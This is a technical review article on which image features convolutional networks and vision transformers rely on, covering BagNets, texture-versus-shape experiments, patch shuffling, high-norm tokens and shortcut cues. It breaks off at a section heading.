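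The exact patch scores make BagNets attractive for medical images, where a doctor may want to check the evidence. *This actually looks like that* (2024) describes a classifier for retinal scans that compares patches with learned examples. These examples covered almost the whole retina in an earlier design with a large receptive field, but only small regions in the BagNet version. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) combines a BagNet with attention. Its evidence maps were more localised than those of a ResNet version, but the ResNet version was better at grading the severity of age-related macular degeneration.

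A single patch is enough for some tasks. In *Look Closer* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images reached 98.78% accuracy using one random patch from each image.

### Do ordinary networks work this way?

BagNets can classify most ImageNet images from small patches alone, but ordinary networks might still use other information. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared the two in several ways.

They first tested VGG-16 on "texturised" photographs, which keep many local features but scramble the overall layout. The algorithm that makes them searches for a new image with the same Gram matrices as the original:

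G_kl = (1/N) Σᵢ F_ki F_li

F_ki is the value of feature map k at position i. The matrix records how strongly each pair of features occurs together, but summing over positions discards where this happens. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1% on the original photographs to 79.4% on the texturised ones, many of which are hard for people to recognise.

This is good evidence that VGG-16 doesn't need the overall layout, although its error rate did double. It is weaker evidence that small patches are enough, because features in deep layers can depend on large regions, and matching them may preserve large fragments of an object. The result may also not generalise, since the algorithm doesn't work for ResNet or DenseNet, another family of deep networks.

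BagNets and VGG-16 also produce similar outputs. The correlation between their logits was 0.70 when the BagNet used 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17-pixel patches and 0.88 with 33-pixel patches. Brendel and Bethge treat this as only a first hint, because two accurate classifiers would agree on most pictures whatever features they used.

In a more informative test, the researchers hid the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the picture, that the 17-pixel BagNet scored highest. VGG-16's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.15, and ResNet-50's fell to 0.26. When they instead chose the squares with the best of four attribution methods, applied to the tested network itself, the averages were 0.16 and 0.38. Patches that matter to a BagNet therefore seem to matter to ordinary networks too. Part of the drop may come from the masks themselves, since Jain and colleagues found that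 blacked-out squares can mislead ResNet-50 even when they hide nothing important.

### The additivity test

In a BagNet, hiding one part of a picture has the same effect whether or not another part is visible. Let δᵢ be a change to region i, such as masking it. Then

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

The left side is the drop in the class score when all the regions are masked together. The right side is the sum of the drops when each region is masked alone. For a BagNet, the two sides are equal if the regions are more than q pixels apart, because no patch then overlaps two of them.

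Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 10 for "bicycle". Masking the front wheel lowers the score to 7, a drop of 3, and masking the back wheel instead lowers it to 6, a drop of 4. If masking both wheels lowers the score to 3, the total drop of 7 equals the sum of the two separate drops, so the wheels contribute additively.

Now suppose the network adds 4 points only when it detects both wheels. Masking either wheel or both lowers the score to 6. The left side is 4 but the right side is 4 + 4 = 8, so the wheels interact.

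Brendel and Bethge tested whether networks combine information from distant parts of an image. They divided each image into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, which masks about a quarter of the picture. They then measured how closely the resulting change in the network's class score correlated with the sum of the changes from masking each square alone. The two should match if the network treats the squares independently. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

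A high correlation doesn't require the two sides to be equal. It would still be perfect if masking everything together always had exactly half the summed effect of the separate masks. Additivity is also different from ignoring arrangement. A network that required at least two wheels would fail the test even if it ignored where they were. One that gave wheels more weight at the bottom of the picture could pass, even though it used their position.

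Brendel and Bethge suggest that deep networks improved on the older feature-counting models mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a fundamentally different strategy. Their results support this for VGG-16, but much less for the deeper networks.

### The same pieces in a new arrangement

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether networks use the arrangement of patches. It uses an image generator to make pairs of pictures, where both pictures in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces in different arrangements. One arrangement might form a wolf and the other an elephant. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed for 1 in 81 pairs, or 1.2%.

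The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, compared with 16.7% for ResNet-50 and about 78% for the best transformers. The published scores fit a test of 72 pairs, in which case 5.5% is only four pairs. The BagNets' low scores make it unlikely that other networks succeed by recognising features at the seams between pieces.

ResNet-50's low score could partly reflect the style of the pictures, which resemble black paintings on a grey background. But Doshi and colleagues also compared the features that networks compute for different pictures. In ResNet-50's last layer, the features of two pictures made from the same pieces were more alike than those of two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces. The reverse was true in EVA-CLIP, one of the best transformers. ResNet-50 therefore seems to represent the pieces more than their arrangement.

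### A cat with an elephant's skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), is the best-known attempt to find out what a network that relies on small regions uses inside them. The picture of a cat with an elephant's skin comes from this paper. The study used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures into 1,280 images in 16 categories. All four networks in the study had classified the original objects and textures correctly.

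The researchers then measured shape bias as

n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape is the number of answers that match the object's shape and n_texture is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose the shape in 95.9% of the counted cases. ResNet-50 chose the texture in 77.9%, VGG-16 in 82.8% and AlexNet in 57.1%.

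The preference for texture depends on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. BagNets trained and tested on the repainted pictures had much lower top-5 accuracy than a ResNet-50 trained and tested the same way.

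| Network | ImageNet | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Geirhos and colleagues take this as evidence that repainting removes the local clues and forces a network to combine information over longer distances. But the 33-pixel BagNet still got almost half the repainted pictures right. The original textures were gone, so its patches must have contained other evidence, probably short pieces of contour.

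### Objections to the experiment

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the images and the procedure:

- The "textures" also contain colours and local shapes. An image with a clock texture, for example, may contain recognisable pieces of clock faces.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture has more area than the shape. This favours the texture in any network that adds up evidence over the image.
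- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

Geirhos and colleagues had run a control relevant to the second objection, in which they filled object outlines with a texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker in this test, as the objection predicts, but a clean outline on white also makes the shape easier to recognise.

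Kim and colleagues add evidence that the two clues weren't equally visible. In their study, people could identify the shape in 78% of the original cue-conflict images but the texture in only 42%. This makes the human preference for shape less impressive, but it doesn't explain the networks' preference for texture, because the shapes were mostly recognisable and the networks still failed to use them.

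Another problem is that shape bias is a ratio. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The ratio can therefore rise because a network has become worse at textures. Doshi and colleagues found that training on repainted pictures greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram scores, so a higher shape bias doesn't mean a network makes more use of how parts are arranged.

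Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with separate images for shape and texture. The shape images are white contours on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside an object. A network's sensitivity is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among its answers, so a correct label ranked first counts as 1 and one ranked fourth counts as 0.25.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
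|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

ResNet-50's nearly equal scores don't show that it relies equally on shape and texture. The shape images come from ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and the texture images from ten others, such as strawberries. A different choice of classes could have made either score higher than the other. Comparisons down a column are safer because every network was tested on the same images, and they show that BagNets with larger patches are more sensitive to shape.

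### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose measuring how much accuracy a network loses when one kind of feature is removed, without forcing it to choose between two. They selected 50 photographs in each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, with a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape.

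Twenty people took the same test. Each saw only one version of any given photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The table shows the share of accuracy that remained after each change.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
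| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |

The finer shuffle hurt the standard ResNet-50 far more than the loss of texture did, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. The newer training recipe, with stronger augmentation and more training, made the same architecture much more robust. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, did slightly better still, and CLIP's transformer matched people at 76%. Newer training was not enough for EfficientNet or MobileNetV3.

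The gap between people and the best networks depends on how answers are counted. In the table, a network's answer counts as correct only if the network gives it a probability above 0.5. If the network's most probable category is taken as its answer instead, ConvNeXtV2's accuracy on the finer shuffle rises from 65% to 75%, about the same as for people, while the standard ResNet-50's rises only to 36%. People could also press a "not clear" button, so neither rule matches their task exactly.

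### Does shuffling isolate local shape?

Shuffling has two effects besides breaking up shapes. It moves the pieces to new places, and it creates false edges where unrelated pieces meet.

Burgert and colleagues tested the false edges separately. They pasted the two-pixel-wide lines where the shuffled pieces met onto the original picture, without moving anything else. The results with an 8 by 8 grid were as follows.

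| | Edges only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91% | 35% |

For the standard ResNet-50, the edges alone produced about half of the total loss, so the fall to 28% with the 6 by 6 grid probably overstates how much the network relies on local shape. The researchers didn't report this control for that grid. They also note that the pasted lines interrupt some real contours, so the control removes a little shape too.

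The newer training recipe cuts rectangles from some pictures and pastes them into others, which might have made the network less sensitive to false edges. But both versions of ResNet-50 lost about the same amount from the edges alone, so this probably isn't the main reason for the improvement. ConvNeXtV2 was much less sensitive to the edges.

Shuffling can also lower the accuracy of a network that ignores arrangement completely. With a 6 by 6 grid, each piece of a 224-pixel image is about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel window fits inside a piece in only five positions along each side, so about 98% of all possible windows cross a seam, and almost all the patches that a BagNet with 33-pixel patches receives would be new. ResNet-50's large drop could therefore arise even if the network relied on regions about that size, so the drop doesn't show that it combines distant parts of an object.

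The comparison between shape and texture is also weak because the changes differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each feature remained, using fine contrast and high-frequency detail for texture, and edges and gradients for shape. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter would have lowered accuracy further, but it would also have removed more of the shape. The results show that ResNet-50 can cope with a substantial loss of texture, but not that it generally relies more on shape than on texture.

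On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a standard ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when texture was reduced and 24% after the finer shuffle. Texture probably matters more here than with 16 categories because many classes, such as dog breeds, differ in fine detail. Shuffling lowered accuracy more than the texture filter did in 88% of classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls, which all have distinctive surfaces.

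Kim and colleagues criticise the suppression test because it doesn't show a stronger preference for shape in networks trained specifically to use shape. The concern is reasonable, but it depends on the training having worked as intended, and Doshi and colleagues' results on repainted pictures give some reason to doubt that it did.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture and what counts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture packed with bottles is a bottle texture even though every bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the outlines of parts as local shape, so typewriter keys could be texture under the first definition or local shape under the second.

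BagNets can classify most ImageNet photographs from regions at most 33 pixels wide. The standard ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy when nine large pieces of an image are rearranged, but only 28% when the pieces are 37 pixels wide. Both results suggest that networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way rely more on evidence within small regions, and that the global arrangement of an object adds relatively little. It is still unclear whether that evidence is mostly texture or mostly short contours.

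### Medical and satellite images

The balance of features varies with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five medical and five satellite datasets and applied the same changes.

Removing colour from medical images greatly reduced performance on most datasets. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are already greyscale. Removing texture mattered for tissue slides and blood cells, but had little effect on photographs of the retina or skin. The researchers attribute the role of colour to its value in diagnosis. That is plausible, but colour can also vary with the camera or the stain, and their test can't separate these differences from signs of disease. The retina model was also only 57.5% accurate on unaltered pictures, so its results are weak evidence of what a good classifier would use.

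Texture mattered more on satellite images than in the other two domains, and shuffling did less damage than on ordinary photographs. This makes sense because a field or a residential area is a repeated pattern with no typical outline, and a small piece of farmland looks like farmland wherever it appears in the image. Removing colour also lowered accuracy noticeably.

These differences come partly from training history. When Burgert and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on satellite images, the performance losses from removing texture or colour shrank by up to 20%, while those from shuffling grew by up to 7%. Two networks with the same architecture and final task can rely on different features.

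## What do vision transformers do with their patches?

A vision transformer can relate patches to one another from its first layer, which a BagNet can't do at all. In 2021, Naseer and colleagues tested how well vision transformers classify images with many patches missing. They blacked out random 16 by 16 pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size. With half of the patches black, DeiT-S still classified about 70% of the photographs correctly. ResNet-50 classified 0.1% correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-B, a larger version of DeiT-S, was still 37% accurate with 90% of the image blacked out.

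Naseer and colleagues credit attention, because its weights depend on the content of the patches and can shift to those still visible. That is plausible, but ResNet-50's score is suspiciously low. Half a photograph contains enough evidence that a network missing only the other half should beat random guessing. Jain and colleagues found that the black squares themselves also mislead ResNet-50.

Another of Naseer and colleagues' experiments supports this. They shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 by 224 square, without hiding any of the scene. DeiT-S scored 62.9% and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. The objects are smaller than usual, but two thirds of the square is also black, and ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions before classifying. The earlier scores of 70% and 0.1% therefore probably reflect the effect of large black areas as well as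 how well each model copes with missing patches.

The transformers' advantage doesn't depend on the class token, since Swin, which averages its tokens instead, was also robust. The advantage mostly remained when the researchers shifted the black squares out of line with the transformers' patch grid, but it shrank considerably when they used much larger squares, which can hide a whole object.

### Architecture or training recipe?

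DeiT's training recipe alters images much more heavily than the usual recipe for ResNet-50. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, removed this difference by training ResNet-50 with the same settings as DeiT-S. They then took photographs that both networks classified correctly and damaged some of the 196 patches in each, using either ordinary corruptions such as noise or adversarial patterns, which an attacker optimises to cause a mistake. The table shows how often each network misclassified the damaged photographs.

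| Damaged patches | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 160 corrupted | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| 1 adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The transformer still handles corrupted patches better, so the architecture probably matters. But ResNet-50 doesn't come close to collapsing, even with about half the patches corrupted. Corruption leaves some of the content visible, so these results can't show how much of the original gap came from the training recipe. Testing the same two networks with blanked patches would show that.

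Adversarial patches reverse the result. One covering 0.5% of the image fools DeiT-S twice as often as ResNet-50. Gu, Tresp and Qin attribute both results to attention, which can give little weight to a noisy patch but a lot to an adversarial one. The largest gradient in the image fell inside the adversarial patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-S and 0.17% for ResNet-50. The researchers aligned the adversarial patch with DeiT's patch grid, which may have made the attack easier.

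One way to keep a single patch from dominating the attention is to divide the numbers that enter the softmax by a temperature greater than 1. If three patches have the numbers 4, 0 and 0, the first gets 96% of the attention without this division and 79% with a temperature of 2.

### Shuffled patches

For a transformer, shuffling the patches is the same as giving them the wrong position vectors. Naseer and colleagues found that shuffling hurt DeiT's performance less than that of convolutional networks. A DeiT trained without position vectors still performed reasonably well, and shuffling hurt it even less.

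This comparison favours transformers. DeiT did best when the shuffled pieces lined up with its own patches, because no patch then contained a seam. A convolutional network's filters cross every seam and respond to the false edges there. The result also depends on the training data. When both were trained on the repainted ImageNet pictures, DeiT networks and a ResNet-50 lost about the same amount of accuracy from shuffling.

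In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined whether the features that survive shuffling are good ones to rely on. They trained a ViT-B/16 only on shuffled images and tested it on intact ones. It reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, just 5 percentage points below the same network with ordinary training. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, its accuracy was 17 points lower than the ordinary network's, a relative drop of almost half.

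The researchers conclude that the surviving features are useful but not robust. The result also fits a slightly different explanation. A network trained on shuffled patches cannot learn outlines that span several patches, and outlines are much of what a cartoon shares with a photograph. Under either explanation, most of the problem does not show up on the ordinary test set.

### Training against the surviving features

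Qin and colleagues then tried to discourage networks from using these features. Their method, negative augmentation, adds a second term to the loss:

L = L(x, y) + λ L_neg(x̃), with L_neg(x̃) = −Σₖ (1/K) log pₖ(x̃)

Here x̃ is the image with its patches shuffled or rotated, or with its centre replaced by patches from the border. K is the number of classes, pₖ is the probability for class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. L_neg is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K, which means the network is as unsure as possible about the scrambled image. A variant of the loss instead pushes the predictions for the original and scrambled images apart.

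The first version, using rotated patches, raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 77.6% to 78.2% on ImageNet, from 20.3% to 21.4% on ImageNet-R, and from 50.8% to 52.4% on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions. The effect is small but probably real, since Qin and colleagues report improvements in more than 20 settings.

One possible reason is that the penalty applies only to scrambled images. A network can avoid it by detecting that the patches don't fit together and giving a low-confidence answer. It could keep using the same fragile features for intact photographs.

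### How information leaves its patch

These experiments change the patches at the input, but inside the network a token need not keep describing the patch it came from. A classifier's loss depends on the predicted label, which is computed from the class token, so it doesn't directly penalize a patch token for losing information about its patch. Each attention layer adds a weighted average of all the tokens' values to every token, so information can move between any two tokens.

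Suppose one patch shows an ox and three show grass, and one entry of each token records the evidence for "ox", starting at 1 for the ox patch and 0 for the grass patches. If every attention weight is 1/4, the first layer adds 0.25 to that entry in each token, giving 1.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. If the class token then averages the four, it receives 0.5, of which 0.1875, more than a third, comes through the grass tokens. None of this evidence came from the grass pixels, so blanking them would not change the result if the attention weights stayed the same.

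### High-norm tokens and registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found patch tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths) in DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels. About 2% of its patch tokens had norms roughly ten times those of the others. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, mainly on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

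To find out what these tokens contained, the researchers trained linear classifiers on one token per image.

| Prediction from one token | Ordinary token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the grid | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm tokens contain less information about their own position than other tokens do, and they are worse for reconstructing their patch's pixels. On the aircraft and car datasets, they contain far more information about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues infer that large transformers learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store global information. This is still the usual account, and *Beyond Semantics* (2026) describes the tokens in the same way.

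Their remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that start with no image content and that the network discards at the end. A single register removed the visible artefacts, but the researchers chose to use four. On one dataset, adding registers to DINOv2 raised the score of a method that uses its features to find objects without labels from 35.3% to 55.4%. With OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the same method's score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. DINOv3 still uses registers, according to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026). *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes an alternative that avoids retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create the high norms.

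Parts of the original account don't generalise. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that high-norm tokens in the largest DINOv2 model tend to fall on redundant patches. But in the next smaller DINOv2 model, some patches received extreme attention without having a high norm. A small OpenCLIP model also had at least as many high-norm tokens as a much larger one, so model size isn't the only cause of these tokens.

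Accounts also differ on what the tokens store. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates high-norm tokens more with texture and structure, and registers more with high-level concepts. Background texture alone could hardly be enough to identify the type of aircraft in 79% of pictures. But a token could store texture from the whole image, including the aircraft, so the two accounts may be compatible.

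### The patch that best matches the class token

Shi and colleagues argue that high norms are only a symptom of a more general behaviour, which they call lazy aggregation. They define a Patch Score as the cosine similarity between a patch token x and the vector q that represents the whole image:

s = (x · q) / (‖x‖ ‖q‖)

For a transformer, q is the output class token, and for a ResNet it is the average of the features over all positions. The second measure, Point-in-Box, is the share of images in which the patch with the highest Patch Score falls inside a box around the object. The researchers used ImageNet photographs with one labelled object.

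| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| DINO, no labels | 71.1% | 45.3% | – |
| OpenCLIP, captions | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

There is good evidence that high-norm tokens aren't the root cause of low Point-in-Box scores. Registers remove the high norms but don't improve the score, and the DINO transformer scores poorly even though it never had high-norm tokens. The low score is also present from the start of training. For a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, it stayed between about 42% and 44% throughout, while Darcet and colleagues saw high norms in DINOv2 only after a third of training.

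At 42.7%, the transformer's best-matching patch seems to fall on the object less often than chance would predict, and the ResNet's 68.4% is not much better than chance. In the August 2026 benchmark of attribution methods, a random point landed in the object's box 61% of the time, though that figure may not carry over exactly because Shi and colleagues selected their photographs differently.

The difference in pooling doesn't explain much of the ResNet's advantage over the transformer. A ResNet's q is an average of the same features that are compared with it, which might help it locate objects. But Shi and colleagues also trained a transformer that averages its patch tokens, and it located objects almost as badly as one that used attention to combine them (15.3% against 14.1% on one dataset).

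### Is the background the evidence?

Shi and colleagues say that transformers use background patches as shortcuts to represent the meaning of the image. However, their masking experiment suggests that the network does not recognise an object by its background, such as an ox by the grass. When they masked patches in the input image, starting with the highest Patch Scores, and ran the network again, accuracy barely changed even with more than half of the patches gone. For ViT-B/16, it rose by up to 1.2%. When they started with the lowest scores, accuracy fell by up to 60% with 70% of the patches masked.

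The patches whose tokens best match the vector that encodes the class mostly show background, so the network evidently could classify the image without their pixels. Attention most likely copied information about the object into those tokens, as in the example with the ox. The evidence for the class still comes from the object's pixels, but some of that information is now in tokens at other positions.

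The experiment leaves two questions open. Similarity doesn't show where the information came from, so the class token may have read it from the background tokens, or both may have received it from the object's tokens. Most ImageNet photographs also show the object clearly, so the background may be unnecessary for them but still influence the answer when the object is small or the scene is misleading.

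### Larger patches and shorter attention

Shi and colleagues attribute lazy aggregation to training labels that describe only the whole image and to attention, which lets any patch exchange information with any other. They tested both by changing the architecture.

Enlarging the patches from 16 to 28 pixels reduced the share of background tokens by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 44% to 52%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. The change also cut the number of tokens in a 224-pixel image from 196 to 64, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having less background.

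Limiting the range of attention is a cleaner test. In a smaller transformer, the researchers replaced global attention with attention inside small windows.

| Layers with windowed attention | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1% |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8% |

Long-range attention seems to move object information into the background, but it also makes the network a better classifier. Changing four layers lowers accuracy only slightly but has little benefit.

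The paper's remedy, LaSt-ViT, avoids most of this trade-off by changing how the network combines its tokens. For each feature, it averages only the K patch tokens with the highest stability score, x̂ / (|x̂ − x| + ε). Here x is the token's value for that feature, x̂ is the value after smoothing the token across its features, and ε prevents division by zero. This change eliminated the high-norm tokens and raised Point-in-Box from 42.7% to 55.1% for the label-trained transformer and from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO.

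It is less clear why the method works. Features in a network have no natural order, so it is not obvious why smoothness across neighbouring features should indicate an object. In a model trained on captions, taking the largest value of each feature over all patches raised a segmentation score from 10.7 to 71.9, and LaSt-ViT reached 75.9. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from no longer mixing in every token. LaSt-ViT was also more accurate on ImageNet, at 56.2% against 53.1% for taking the largest value.

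### Removing a cue halfway through the network

Information about the background can also spread to other parts of the network. In *Inference Dynamics* (November 2026), Wang and Lu tested how long a network's reliance on a cue remains reversible. They used two datasets with deliberate shortcuts. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto land or water, with 95% of the training birds on the matching background. UrbanCars pairs city and country cars with a matching background and a matching extra object, each 95% of the time.

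The researchers ran the same network on an original image and on a copy with the cue removed, for example with the water replaced by land. At layer l, they replaced the original run's tokens at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run, then ran the remaining layers. For a convolutional network, they replaced the corresponding positions in the feature maps.

Locality measures where the two runs differ:

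L_l = Σ_(u in cue) ‖h⁺(u) − h⁻(u)‖ / Σ_(all u) ‖h⁺(u) − h⁻(u)‖

Here h⁺(u) and h⁻(u) are the features at location u with and without the cue. Withdrawability measures how much of the cue's effect the replacement undoes:

W_l = (z − z_l) / (z − z⁻)

where z is the original score for the predicted class, z⁻ is the score without the cue, and z_l is the score after the replacement at layer l. Suppose removing the water lowers the "waterbird" score from 8 to 5. If replacing the water tokens at an early layer lowers it to 5.3, W is 2.7/3 = 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, W is 0.1.

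Wang and Lu define "evidence lock-in" as the point where W drops to 0.2 or less for at least three layers in a row. The third column shows how often locality fell to half its initial value before lock-in, among cases where both happened. Depth runs from 0 at the first tested layer to 1 at the last.

| Dataset and network | Lock-in occurs | Locality falls first | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
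| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 84.7% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 88.5% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 79.6% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 82.9% | 0.62 |

In most cases, then, the cue's influence first spreads beyond its original location and later can no longer be undone from that location. The depth at which this happens depends somewhat on how the researchers removed the cue. The depths found with two different ways of choosing a new background had a rank correlation of 0.79 across images.

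### Does the class token explain lock-in?

In the transformer, lock-in is partly a result of how it is measured. Wang and Lu never replace the class token, which is the only token the classifier reads after the last block. Replacing patch tokens at that point can't change the score, so W must be zero. Lock-in at a depth of 0.57, around block 7 of 12, may simply mean that the class token already contains most of the evidence by then. Replacing the class token along with the cue's tokens would test this. If W then returned to nearly 1, the influence would be in the class token rather than spread among the other patches.

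The ResNet-50 results are more informative because that network has no class token. It ends by averaging the features over all positions and applying a linear classifier, so W at the last layer is exactly the share of the cue's effect that comes from the replaced positions. If W is still below 0.2 there, more than 80% of the background's effect on the score comes from positions outside the background mask, such as those on the bird.

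Convolutions alone can cause this, since a deep unit centred on the bird also receives input from the water around it. When Wang and Lu enlarged the replaced region to allow for this, lock-in came later but remained common.

### Evidence Reset

Wang and Lu's method, Evidence Reset, uses these measurements to choose where to intervene. During training, it selects the layer before lock-in with the highest (1 − L_l)W_l, where the cue has begun to spread but can still be removed. A small network learns to predict this layer from the image and a mask of the cue. A second network learns to fill in the cue's tokens from the surrounding tokens, as if the cue were absent.

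The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. This is the accuracy on the hardest combination of class and cue, such as waterbirds on land.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Removing the cue from the input image | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Reset at the best fixed layer | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |

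Choosing a layer for each image added 2.4 and 3.4 points over the best fixed layer. This is the fairest comparison, because both used the same reset network and training data. The gain over editing the input was larger, but part of it may come from training, because the reset network also learned from the correct labels.

Wang and Lu also report that the best reset before lock-in gives worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best reset after it. But they trained the reset network only at layers before each image's lock-in point, so its worse results at later layers could be due to a lack of training there.

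Evidence Reset's main practical limitation is that it needs a mask of the cue for every new image, so someone must already know what the shortcut is and where it appears. GroupDRO, a training method that focuses on the worst-performing group, needs no mask at test time and reached 91.0% on Waterbirds and 68.9% on UrbanCars.

### Can one read a token as a description of its patch?

Even ordinary tokens contain much information from outside their own patch. In Darcet and colleagues' test, a single ordinary DINOv2 token, from a patch 14 pixels wide, was enough to identify the ImageNet class in 65.8% of photographs. The BagNet with 17-pixel patches reached only 58.7%, even after combining evidence from every patch in the image. DINOv2 is a much larger model trained on far more data, but one 14-pixel patch probably could not supply that much information alone.

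Ordinary tokens also keep some local information. A linear model predicted the positions of ordinary DINOv2 tokens with an average error of 0.79 on the patch grid, compared with 5.09 for high-norm tokens. DINOv2's training includes predicting the content of masked patches, as Baxevanakis and colleagues explain, and this may be part of the reason. A network trained only on image labels doesn't have to make such predictions, so its late tokens probably describe their patches less reliably.

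This matters for any heatmap that assigns a late token's content to the patch at the same position. Attention rollout does this when it treats attention to a token as attention to its patch, and a map of Patch Scores does it too. Such a map can mark the grass as the best match for "ox" even if the answer would be the same without the grass. Only removing the grass from the input can show whether its pixels mattered. Replacing tokens in a middle layer instead shows where the information is by that point, and for a transformer that test has to include the class token.

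## Which clues come from the camera, the file or the cutting?

Networks can also use clues that come from the lens, the software that saved the file or the way researchers cut up the image, rather than from the scene itself. Researchers found several of these while training networks without human labels. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict where one patch of a photograph lay relative to a neighbouring patch. There are eight possible answers, such as "above" or "lower right", and the photograph itself supplies the correct one. The researchers hoped that the network would have to recognise a cat's ear and a cat's face to place one above the other, and that the features it learned would then help with other tasks.

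### Lines that continue across the cut

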